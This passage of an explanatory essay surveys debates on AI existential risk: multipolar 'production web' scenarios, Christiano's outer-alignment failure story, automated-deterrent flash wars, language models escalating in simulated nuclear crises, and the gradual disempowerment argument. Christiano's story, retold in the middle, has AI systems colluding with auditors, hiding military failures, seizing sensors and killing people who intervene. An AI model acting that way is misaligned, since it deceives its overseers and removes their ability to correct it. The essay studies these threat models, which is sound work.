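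Shulman argued that if alignment works well enough that an AI system will not blatantly lie to its own user about a coming extermination, superintelligent advisers would tell these governments what unregulated competition was leading to, including the leaders' own deaths. Within a country, the advisers would help officials detect and suppress any AI company or product that threatened to overthrow the state. Between countries, a handful of governments could force a slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain and strong enough to give up a lot for caution while staying ahead of smaller actors. He concluded that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would seem to remove "a supermajority of the risk". In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed how credible AI advisers could have let the world avoid COVID-19.

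Shulman acknowledged two limits to his argument. The balance of power could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them. The United States and China might also knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably would not. Another participant suggested that mostly intent-aligned military systems might start a catastrophic war by misjudgement, but Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand control to systems so bad at forecasting.

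The weakest step is from knowing about the danger to acting on it. Shulman expected governments to treat it like nuclear war, where leaders fear for their own lives, rather than like climate change, where the harm is spread out and the benefits of restraint go largely to others. The production web has features of both, since it ends in everyone's death but makes people richer for years. In Critch's stories, the public sees the danger only when the companies have become too entrenched to shut down. Honest forecasts would let people see it earlier, perhaps by years. Whether that would be enough depends on how convincing a forecast can be while every visible sign is good. The same doubt applies to the gradual disempowerment argument.

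Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom in giving up control of their technology. Critch himself saw at least a 10% chance that, during this century, two or more cultures would progressively give up control of their technology and its safety until humanity went extinct against its will. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world at about 3% at most. He said both figures were much lower than about three years earlier, because AI researchers had become more willing to discuss such outcomes and governments were pushing to regulate the industry. By the time of his 2024 essay, he had become far more pessimistic.

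### A subculture with obedient machines

Critch gave an example of how a race could begin without leaders stopping it. Two competing cultures, A and B, both have transformative AI and want to preserve human values. Inside A, a subculture he called A′ begins to put efficient business ahead of those values. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. A′ comes to dominate public debate in A and makes A more productive than B, for example by building fully automated companies. By the time A threatens B geopolitically, A's leaders have too little power to suppress A′, and B lets a similar subculture develop to keep up. Power passes to people who don't care whether humanity survives, and they eventually lose control too, through carelessness or by choice.

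Critch stressed that the members of A′ are misaligned with human survival while their technology is aligned with them. This is the closest of his proposals in the exchange to a catastrophe without misaligned AI, but it relies on people with bad or reckless goals. It also leaves the last step unexplained, since people should not lose control of obedient machines against their will. Critch later addressed part of this problem in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, which describes the extinction as "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans".

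Christiano asked why A′ would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to have more influence later. Critch answered that the easiest way for B to gain influence would often be to invest in A′'s companies or copy them. This would fill the world with processes like those of A′, which could coordinate easily because they shared one simple goal, while A and B kept arguing over whose culture should win.

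He was drawing on an idea from Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk. In a human company, the cost of coordinating employees grows faster than the number of employees, which limits how large the company can get. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) pointed out that many copies of one AI system, all aligned to a single person, would avoid much of this cost and could profitably take over much larger parts of the economy. The later essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes much the same advantage and predicts that such a firm will look from outside like one intelligence that spreads ideas instantly and without loss.

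Christiano did not think this applied to the production web, whose companies compete with one another for profit. He argued that a natural monopoly in the web would charge other members the most profitable price, not the lowest one it could afford. In his example of American and Chinese widget makers, an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms for free would lose ground to American firms that sold theirs, and selling them at a good price would also be better for the United States. He asked for a concrete example of how the production-minded parts of two cultures could cooperate to overwhelm both. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might well agree to lower prices for each other if both gained. He was more concerned that the parts of an institution that become good at bargaining with outsiders will be the fast, simple ones, which care less about human existence than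 the institution as a whole does, and that these parts will gradually take it over.

This still doesn't explain why indifference to human survival would itself be an advantage. Under Dai's mechanism, uniform values of any kind are an advantage, so copies loyal to one humane owner would coordinate as well as copies loyal to a ruthless one. The mechanism would also tend to produce fewer, larger actors, which could reach Shulman's bargain more easily. Critch's argument also requires that simple aims such as growth be easier to share than human ones. That is plausible, but he gave no worked example and said he would try to sort out the confusions in a new post.

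### The same events with a different diagnosis

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish "Another (outer) alignment failure story", which he had written a few months earlier. "Outer" means that the fault lies in the objective people train a system on, not in the system learning some other goal. Christiano did not offer the story as his main forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expected and society copes better, but the outcome is still worse than he expected.

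Much of the story could come from the production web. AI systems take over factories, shipping, finance and weapons design. Most of the new industry makes parts for other new industry, and human chief executives sound as if they understand it only because AI assistants write their talking points. People are getting richer but feel uneasy. They could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

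The main difference is how well society responds. When an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, or an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter, people correct the training so that fraud discovered later counts heavily against the system. When drones in a war game let the enemy take a city and tamper with communications to hide it, people add satellites and other independent checks. These fixes work until AI systems design and run the checks too, and people can no longer tell a sound warning from a bogus one. The systems have learned to make sure that nothing ever looks wrong, and eventually the surest way to do that is to seize the sensors, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

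Christiano said that every machine in this story is misaligned, and he rejected the reading that the machines were helpful but thwarted by how they interacted. Competition matters because it keeps people from stopping, but the machines end human control because of their goals. The story also challenges Critch's hopes for better institutions. One commenter described those hopes as safety through constant vigilance, in which regulators and monitors keep slightly misaligned systems in check, and saw Christiano's story as an example of vigilance that works for a while and then fails catastrophically.

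The researcher Rohin Shah reviewed the two stories together in the *Alignment Newsletter* and found them quite similar. He thought Critch's framing emphasised a failure of coordination and Christiano's a failure of intent alignment, but that if people eliminated either failure, or made it much less severe, neither story would seem very plausible. Critch replied that he agreed.

Given that agreement, the 2021 stories do not show that catastrophe would follow even if every AI system did what its operator wanted, because they require poor alignment as well as poor coordination. Competition then plays much the same role as in Carlsmith's argument, and Shulman described it that way, as the main reason anyone would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Critch could still be right about where extra effort is most useful, because preventing either failure would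 be enough to prevent the disaster, and companies have a commercial reason to work on alignment that they may not have to work on cooperation. Shah guessed that additional technical research was better directed at intent alignment, though he thought it mattered more which topic a given researcher found interesting. Critch agreed emphatically with the second point.

The remaining disagreement was over facts that nobody knew in 2021. One commenter suspected that it depended on what a check-in between a board and its AI system would involve. If a single team could do it properly in a couple of days, a system that needed one would be only slightly misaligned, as Critch supposed. If it took a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description would be more accurate. Critch and Christiano also disagreed about when companies would deploy their systems. Critch expected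 them to deploy a system once it was reliable enough to preserve its owners' competitive advantage, which is a lower standard than preserving humanity. Christiano found this hard to reconcile with the story, in which the owners end up with no profits. They did not settle how alignment research would affect deployment dates, partly because, as Critch noted, confidentiality agreements covered much of the information about companies' plans and standards.

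## War between automated deterrents

The second part of Critch's post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, is about war, so the question of why obedient machines would turn on their owners mostly doesn't arise. Two governments could destroy each other with machines that work exactly as built until one of them makes a mistake.

### Critch's flash war

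Critch imagines two countries, A and B, that each develop AI to monitor the other's nuclear arsenal or fleet of autonomous weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In version 1a, both countries set their systems to respond automatically to a perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. A's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In version 1b, teams of people watch the systems' output, under public orders to retaliate with the same total force. A's system malfunctions and gives one team false information, and the resulting war again kills everyone.

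People do in 1b what software does in 1a, but the outcome is the same. Critch therefore sees one process behind both, as he does with the production web, and calls it "the deterrence of major threats with major threats". Neither government wants a war, and neither system has a goal its makers did not intend. The faulty system misperceives the world, as Carlsmith's trading system did when it misjudged a share price.

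People and software are not fully interchangeable in a deterrent, because people can disobey. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. But people do not always catch such errors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated American missile-defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

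Critch also assumes without argument that the war kills everyone. Researchers disagree about whether even a full nuclear exchange would kill everyone, and a war with survivors would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered. His slower variant leads to extinction more directly, through a long world war in which each side reluctantly builds more and more lethal robots to target the other's citizens and leaders until nobody is left. He adds that a slow war gives peacemakers more chances to step in.

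### Accident, misuse and structure

Critch accepts that one could call a flash war an accident. He takes the alternative label, "structural risk", from the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. When they published *Thinking About Risks From AI* in 2019, most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse, such as faking videos to disrupt politics, and accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways. *Thinking About Risks From AI* objects that both categories concentrate on the last step before the harm. From a structural perspective, analysts also examine how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation affects the technology.

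Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main historical example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn largely defensive decisions into a world war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology could contribute to a disaster even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

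Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss an apparent accident in 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but so would different incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether changing one person's behaviour would greatly reduce the risk. If it would not, they compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

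Other writers then began to use "structural risk" for a separate class of dangers. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) replied in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structural risk is mainly a perspective, which people can also apply to accidents and misuse. So it makes little sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural, though one can ask how important structural causes are to a given risk. They distinguish AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, from "non-AI" risks, which AI helps to cause but whose harm need not involve AI. Clarke later commented that even this terminology can confuse people, and that it is enough to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence, incentives or a mixture of them.

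The accident in the flash war is a system's false report of an attack, which better sensors or more careful testing would make less likely. The structural condition is the threat the two countries pose to each other. Preventing one malfunction leaves both countries exposed to the next as long as that threat remains. Without it, the same false report would be an embarrassing error that someone corrects the next morning.

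A rough calculation shows how the two causes combine. Suppose that in any given year there is a 1% chance that a false alarm gets past every check. The chance of at least one in a century is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If engineers made such alarms ten times rarer, the figure would fall to about 10%, but the risk would keep accumulating for as long as both threats stood. Reducing false alarms and withdrawing the threats are both worthwhile, and Critch treats them as complementary.

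Calling such a war an accident may also be too lenient on the governments. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post pointed out that lawyers recognize several grades between intent and accident, including recklessness, where someone knows that an action might cause harm and does it anyway. That may describe a government that orders total retaliation based on a machine's output, since it knows that machines fail.

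### Why a government might give up the choice

Governments have a reason to take this risk. A threat deters only if the other side believes it, and an enemy may doubt that any leader would order the deaths of millions after deterrence had failed. A machine that retaliates automatically removes that doubt. The Soviet Union built a system on this principle, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues note that such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that people cannot intervene. But if people cannot intervene, they also cannot stop the machine from retaliating after a false alarm.

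Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier survey experiments suggested that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But seven of the nine nuclear powers have publicly said, in some form, that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pressure to automate may be stronger for other weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed.

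### An honest mistake by aligned systems

Version 1a has no misaligned agent because its machine is simple. The view that alignment would prevent catastrophe faces a harder case when the machines are sophisticated advisers that try to do what their leaders want. One commenter on Critch's post raised such a case with Carl Shulman.

In the commenter's version, leaders on both sides delegate most military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe are extremely competent at making them. The systems are mostly intent-aligned. They make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate, tell their leaders, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy and will not end in catastrophe. Something then triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that their best remaining option is to keep relying on the systems. Since neither side knows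 how far the other will go, the systems keep fighting until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery. At every step, the leaders and their systems think they are acting in the leaders' interests.

Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand control to such incompetent systems, since he expected that any AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons on its own would not be awful at forecasting the danger. He accepted that bargaining might fail and destroy both sides, but he thought this should not surprise leaders on average, because their systems should have been giving them well-calibrated warnings.

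The commenter was less sure that leaders would refuse to delegate. They might see their systems outperform people in many other fields and wrongly assume the same was true of war. Competition could push them to deploy the systems before testing that assumption properly, and governments have relied on overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge the systems correctly, that might be because researchers had already built realistic simulations and other tools for studying how AI systems handle conflict. The power to take back control would not necessarily help either, since leaders in a fast war might fear that using it would put them at a decisive disadvantage.

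The lack of data on nuclear war also supports the rejoinder. Forecasters learn calibration by comparing predictions with outcomes, and no war between two nuclear powers has escalated to a full nuclear exchange. A system could have an excellent record on every prediction people can check and still be wrong about such a war. But an aligned system should also detect and report that it lacks the evidence. The story therefore requires systems that are overconfident as well as incompetent, and leaders who never get a second opinion. That is possible, but it is a more specific failure than "mostly intent-aligned" suggests.

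Of the cases so far, this one depends least on the machines' goals. The machines are already aligned with their leaders, and both sets of leaders want to survive. Both sides lack sound judgement about an unfamiliar kind of war and an agreement that would let them stand down.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, place this failure in a broader classification based on what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite having the same goal. In one experiment, they trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, which required drivers to yield to emergency vehicles on opposite sides of the road. The pair failed to clear a path in 77.5% of simulations, compared with 5% for models without this training. Collusion is cooperation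 that people do not want, as when pricing software at competing petrol stations learns to keep prices high.

Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. The flash war is an example, since each side wants an advantage but both prefer peace to annihilation. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, but warn that conflict may get worse as capabilities improve. This weakens Shulman's reply, because a system can accurately foresee a disaster and still be unable to make the other side trust its promises.

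They also state that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives may still produce "arbitrarily disastrous outcomes", but they don't estimate how likely this is. Most of their examples are deliberately modest in scale, so the report is better evidence for the mechanism of the flash war than for its ending. Their remedies include restricting the commitments that AI systems can make, keeping people in the loop, and designing systems that can renegotiate when circumstances change. Automated commitments may also help prevent war, since a government that can use a machine to make a threat believable may be able to do the same for a promise.

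### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave in such situations, though only in games. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. A built-in malfunction occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

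Nuclear threats appeared in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Three all-out wars occurred. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the malfunction caused the other two. In those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and the random escalation raised each to the top of the scale. The malfunction led to all-out war only because the players had already escalated so far, so Payne's game reproduces Critch's point on a small scale.

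The sample is small, and stronger models have since replaced all three. Payne assigned the leaders personalities, one of them risk-tolerant, so some of the aggression may come from the role. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in games with a deadline, but the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. No people played the same game for comparison.

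*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found much more restraint. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the countries and wording, and asked each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers. These were single multiple-choice questions with no opponent, so the difference from Payne's results may come from the contest itself. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The study has no human answers for comparison and no correct answers to score against. Even so, a leader could easily misjudge the competence of an adviser whose recommendation changes when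 the question is repeated.

### An old danger made faster

A flash war does not need advanced AI. Version 1b requires only a sensor, a threat and people under orders to carry it out, and all three existed during the Cold War. Perimeter brought automation close to version 1a decades before modern language models. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that current early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches.

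AI could make the old danger worse in two ways. First, it could weaken each side's ability to strike back after an attack, which nuclear deterrence depends on. If AI helped a country find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, the rival might fear losing them and fire first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the fighting might then involve no AI, so this is a "non-AI" risk in Clarke and Whittlestone's sense.

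The other is speed. Automated systems can shorten the time people have to decide, even though missiles take just as long to arrive. A very fast exchange of cyberattacks might also spread by mistake into nuclear command systems and look like preparation for a first strike. Nobody can halt a missile in flight the way stock exchanges can automatically halt trading when prices move too sharply. Still, better early warning could give leaders more time, and Hammond and colleagues think that sufficiently robust systems might avoid some of the errors of judgement that make human conflicts worse.

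The effect depends on what governments build. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that AI was already entering nuclear systems without adequate safety frameworks, and called for new reviews in every nuclear-armed country. Such reviews address malfunctions, while the mutual threat between states is a matter for arms control. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, and other agreements built over decades have since collapsed.

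## The gradual disempowerment argument

The gradual disempowerment argument describes a loss of human control that, unlike a flash war, has no clear starting point. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published it in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*. Krueger had earlier written *ARCHES* with Critch. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed in July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

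The gradual disempowerment argument holds that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without human participation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. AI that did the same work better and more cheaply would remove that need. Human influence could then decline even if no AI system sought power and no person wanted the result.

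### The argument in six claims

1. Large social systems such as the economy, culture and the state are fairly well aligned with people today, in the sense that they tend to produce outcomes people want. Nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They do it explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
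3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will chase the rewards more effectively and make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate it in the others.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

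Carlsmith judges an AI system's alignment against its makers' intentions. Nobody designed the economy, so Kulveit and colleagues judge its alignment by how closely its outcomes match human preferences. "Alignment" still has a definite meaning when applied to a society, but a looser one, because an economy can become less aligned without any designer having made a mistake.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 forum essay, questions the argument's starting point. It objects that the paper gives no measure of "fairly aligned" and retreats in a footnote to saying that there is some alignment worth losing. The essay cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 American policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

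This finding damages the argument less than it might seem to. If votes count for little and the American government still does a good deal for ordinary people, something other than voting must be keeping it roughly aligned with their interests, and that may be its dependence on their work. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, takes this view in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks people's control over their governments is already weak, and that Western states have treated them well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth.

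### The economy

People steer an economy by spending and working. By the paper's figures, household consumption in the United States is about 70% of output and labour receives about 60% of output, so companies have to make things people will buy and offer terms workers will accept. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. AI could compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, including any new jobs that growth creates.

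*Gradual Disempowerment* gives several reasons why employers would replace people even if they preferred not to. One is competitive pressure, which also drives the production web. Duvenaud adds that replacing people can look like the responsible choice, because once machines perform surgery better than humans, a hospital would be risking patients' lives by putting a human in charge.

Another reason is scalability. A human expert takes years to train and can't be copied, but a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers it runs on. Governance gaps also encourage companies to replace workers. Minimum wages, safety rules, social insurance and income tax apply to human work and have few equivalents for AI, so switching may save money even when the AI is no better. Anticipatory disinvestment adds to this, as investors and students who expect human skills to lose their value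 stop spending money on them before that happens. Workers then become less able to compete, which helps make the expectation come true.

A standard objection from economists is that, because of comparative advantage, people should always find work at some wage, however good machines become. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she does not spend on law. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit answers that the lawyer's time is scarce only because there is one of her. If the operator of an AI system can start another copy, one more task costs no more than running that copy.

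Kulveit says the theory remains true but is consistent with wages 10,000 times below the legal minimum. At that ratio, $10 an hour becomes a tenth of a cent, and a worker at that wage may not be worth managing. Duvenaud compares such workers to 12-year-olds, whom few firms would hire even at a dollar an hour and even if it were legal.

In the end state, companies trade mostly with one another, as in the production web, and human customers are a small part of the market. Kulveit adds that AI systems might come to own capital and spend it on their own goals. Production would then follow their demand as it now follows people's.

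### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper distinguishes two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need to live.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, all of which go to people as income, and people spend 10 of those units on the land and energy used to produce their food and housing. Output then grows by 4% a year but people's income grows by only 1.1%, and the population stays constant.

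| | At the start | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | about 5,050 |
| People's income | 100 | about 300 |
| People's share | 100% | about 6% |

Average income never falls during that century, and by the end people are three times as rich. But they direct only about a seventeenth of the economy, down from all of it at the start. This relative disempowerment would be easy to mistake for success.

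Whether it turns into absolute disempowerment depends on prices. If machines compete for the same land and energy, and the price of both rises in step with output, the 10 units that people need will cost about 505. People have 300, so they can buy only about three-fifths of what they need to live, however many cheap gadgets they own. If the price rises only 20-fold, the same necessities cost 200 and everyone lives comfortably. The break-even point is a 30-fold rise. The growth rates are invented, but the example shows that a rising income protects people only if it rises fast enough relative to the price of things that nobody can make more of.

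Duvenaud expects services and most goods to become much cheaper, and he thinks there may be a long period when people enjoy luxury apartments and nobody has much reason to push them further aside. The danger begins, in his account, when the machine economy has doubled often enough for land or power to become scarce. He imagines a household on one acre whose neighbours come to see its use of the land and sunshine as criminally decadent. He points out that people already accept a milder version of this when they praise property taxes for moving older owners out of houses that are too big for them.

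### Culture

People also shape culture, both by choosing what to read, watch and repeat and because, until recently, every idea needed a human mind to produce it and pass it on. Ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to die out with them. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex. A crusade and the Inquisition did more to end the sect than its own rules did, but that also fits his point, since groups with a less workable culture tend to lose out to others.

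AI could loosen both constraints. It can write, compose and keep someone company at any hour, cheaply and to each person's taste, so people have ordinary reasons to prefer it. AI systems can also pass ideas to one another without human involvement. An ideology that favoured human extinction would once have destroyed the society that adopted it, but it could persist if the AI systems spreading it could survive without people. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rejects much of the gradual disempowerment argument but accepts that removing this limit makes cultural change more frightening.

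In the milder end state, people have more entertainment than ever and little say in where their culture is going. In the more severe one, the culture around them exploits their psychological weaknesses or no longer treats human survival as important. The cultural part of the argument is the least developed, and it depends heavily on the economic part. While people have most of the money, producers have to please them, and a culture that made them miserable would lose customers. This limit on harmful ideas therefore disappears completely only if human purchasing power does too.

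### The state

Citizens influence a state by voting, but also because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police. Duvenaud notes that even North Korea has to feed its farmers and soldiers. If governments drew their revenue from taxes on AI profits and used machines to administer and enforce the law, they would have much less reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content.

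Governments would have reasons to make the change anyway, because rival states would be doing the same and AI would make administration cheaper and security forces stronger. Politicians who used AI advisers would at first represent their voters better. Over time they might depend on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, until human judgement looked like an inefficiency or a security risk. Duvenaud expects candidates to promise to protect jobs and keep humans involved, then find they have no workable policy for doing so.

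Security matters most because it is the last resort. Someone who announces a coup today has to persuade commanders and soldiers, who may refuse. With an automated army, the plotters would only need to control the software. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow weakening of people's ties to the state followed by a faster seizure of power, perhaps by a small group. The paper's narrower claim is that people could end up in much the same position even without a coup.

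### Why the systems would fail together

People often use one system to correct another. Voters push for laws when employers treat workers badly, and journalists expose governments that abuse their power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these corrections would become less and less effective, because economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, while cultural change affects how people vote and what they buy.

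The most obvious response to lost wages is a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Households without wages would have only their votes, and would depend on the government for everything they bought. Duvenaud thinks many citizens would become full-time activists, because persuading the government to favour their group would be the only way left to get ahead. That pressure would give the government a motive to reduce its citizens' power. Meanwhile the companies that gained from replacing workers would have more money to spend on lobbying and the media, so they would fund much of the public debate over citizens' income.

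A basic income would also need rules about who qualifies. If every new person received one and nobody worked, large families would be a cost to everyone else, and Duvenaud expects that some limit on reproduction would be needed. Badly written rules could leave people competing to have as many children as possible to keep their share.

### Lost wages and lost control

The step from losing wages to losing control is weaker than it looks. In an economy of 100 units, say, 60 go to labour and 40 to the owners of capital. If machines take over all the work, the owners receive all 100, but if people own all the machines, people as a whole still receive everything. This makes some people much poorer than others, which is bad, but it does not by itself move any influence from people to machines. Davidson also makes this objection.

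A falling labour share does not have to make workers poorer either. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it examined, so a technology that lowered the share would raise pay. However, its model assumes that firms still hire people, and the paper warns of political dangers if workers own little capital.

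Kulveit answers that ownership depends on power. Most property, he says, is an entry in a database kept by a state or a company, and it means something only as long as the state is willing and able to enforce it. Colonial and totalitarian regimes have repeatedly shown how quickly that can change. He adds that AI systems much more capable than people might influence what people want, as parents influence a five-year-old, so even people whose property is secure might not meaningfully be in control.

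Duvenaud's historical parallel is the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He sees the same pattern in how hard it was for ordinary investors to buy shares in companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which were both private when he spoke. The parallel fits people whose wealth is in houses or pensions better than it fits the owners of AI companies, who already hold the new source of wealth, so it is better evidence that most people could lose their influence than that everyone could. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep some small rent forever.

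Countries that live off natural resources are the closest test we have of how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has made many citizens comfortable. Duvenaud more accurately describes Saudi Arabia as having a well-connected class with undemanding jobs and very little political room to manoeuvre. These cases suggest that citizens can keep their income after losing their political voice, at least while the resource money lasts.

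Norway is the main counterexample. It puts its oil profits into a national fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run the country. Its case therefore shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they can survive when the state no longer needs people. The autocracies are also an imperfect test, because they all rely on human soldiers and officials.

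### Whether people could take control back

Losing influence for a generation would not be an existential catastrophe. The loss would be permanent only if it removed, for good, every realistic means of restoring that influence. People with working elections and three times their old income would still have such means, even if they received only 6% of output.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would accept disempowerment passively. He argues that Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Technological upheaval has historically provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811–12 to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička expects conflict between groups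 that depend on the AI industry and groups that it has pushed aside, with results that nobody can extrapolate from present trends. He also thinks a "global and permanent" outcome assumes that every country adopts AI in the same way, although the United States, the European Union and China already regulate it quite differently.

His criticism exposes a gap in the argument, but his examples are better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. He concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breakers were often short-lived. The screenwriters won rules on AI, but they could do so because studios needed scripts, and under the argument, that kind of leverage would disappear. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting, and any gains have to last after that dependence ends. According to Jedlička, the paper assumes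 that security forces equipped with AI would contain any later revolt.

A country that kept people in important roles would preserve some human influence and show others that it was possible, but Duvenaud expects such a country to be at a competitive disadvantage. How much that matters depends on the size of the disadvantage, which nobody has measured. Christiano and Critch could not settle the same question about firms.

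Duvenaud argues that whether disempowerment becomes permanent depends on timing. At present people have a great deal of influence but coordinate badly. He expects AI to make agreements much easier to reach and enforce while human influence declines. If effective global coordination arrives before people lose their influence, they can help write the terms, which could protect them indefinitely. If it arrives afterward, it would make their exclusion permanent. This is more persuasive than assuming that the drift toward disempowerment never reverses, though it leaves open whether coordination or the loss of influence will come first.

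### Whether the outcome would be a catastrophe

Almost everyone would call the process a catastrophe if it ended in extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it could, because keeping billions of people alive takes a lot of land and energy that a machine economy could use for something else. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, found this hard to believe. He would expect some agreement that let people keep half of the Earth's surface, since it is negligible compared with the resources of the solar system.

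Duvenaud asked who would be on the other side of that agreement. Monkeys in a forest beside a growing city might be safe if a single government decided to protect the forest. Without one, each new settler has a reason to take a little more, and the monkeys could die out without anyone deciding that they should. This argument depends on the machine economy remaining divided, which is in tension with his expectation that coordination will become much easier.

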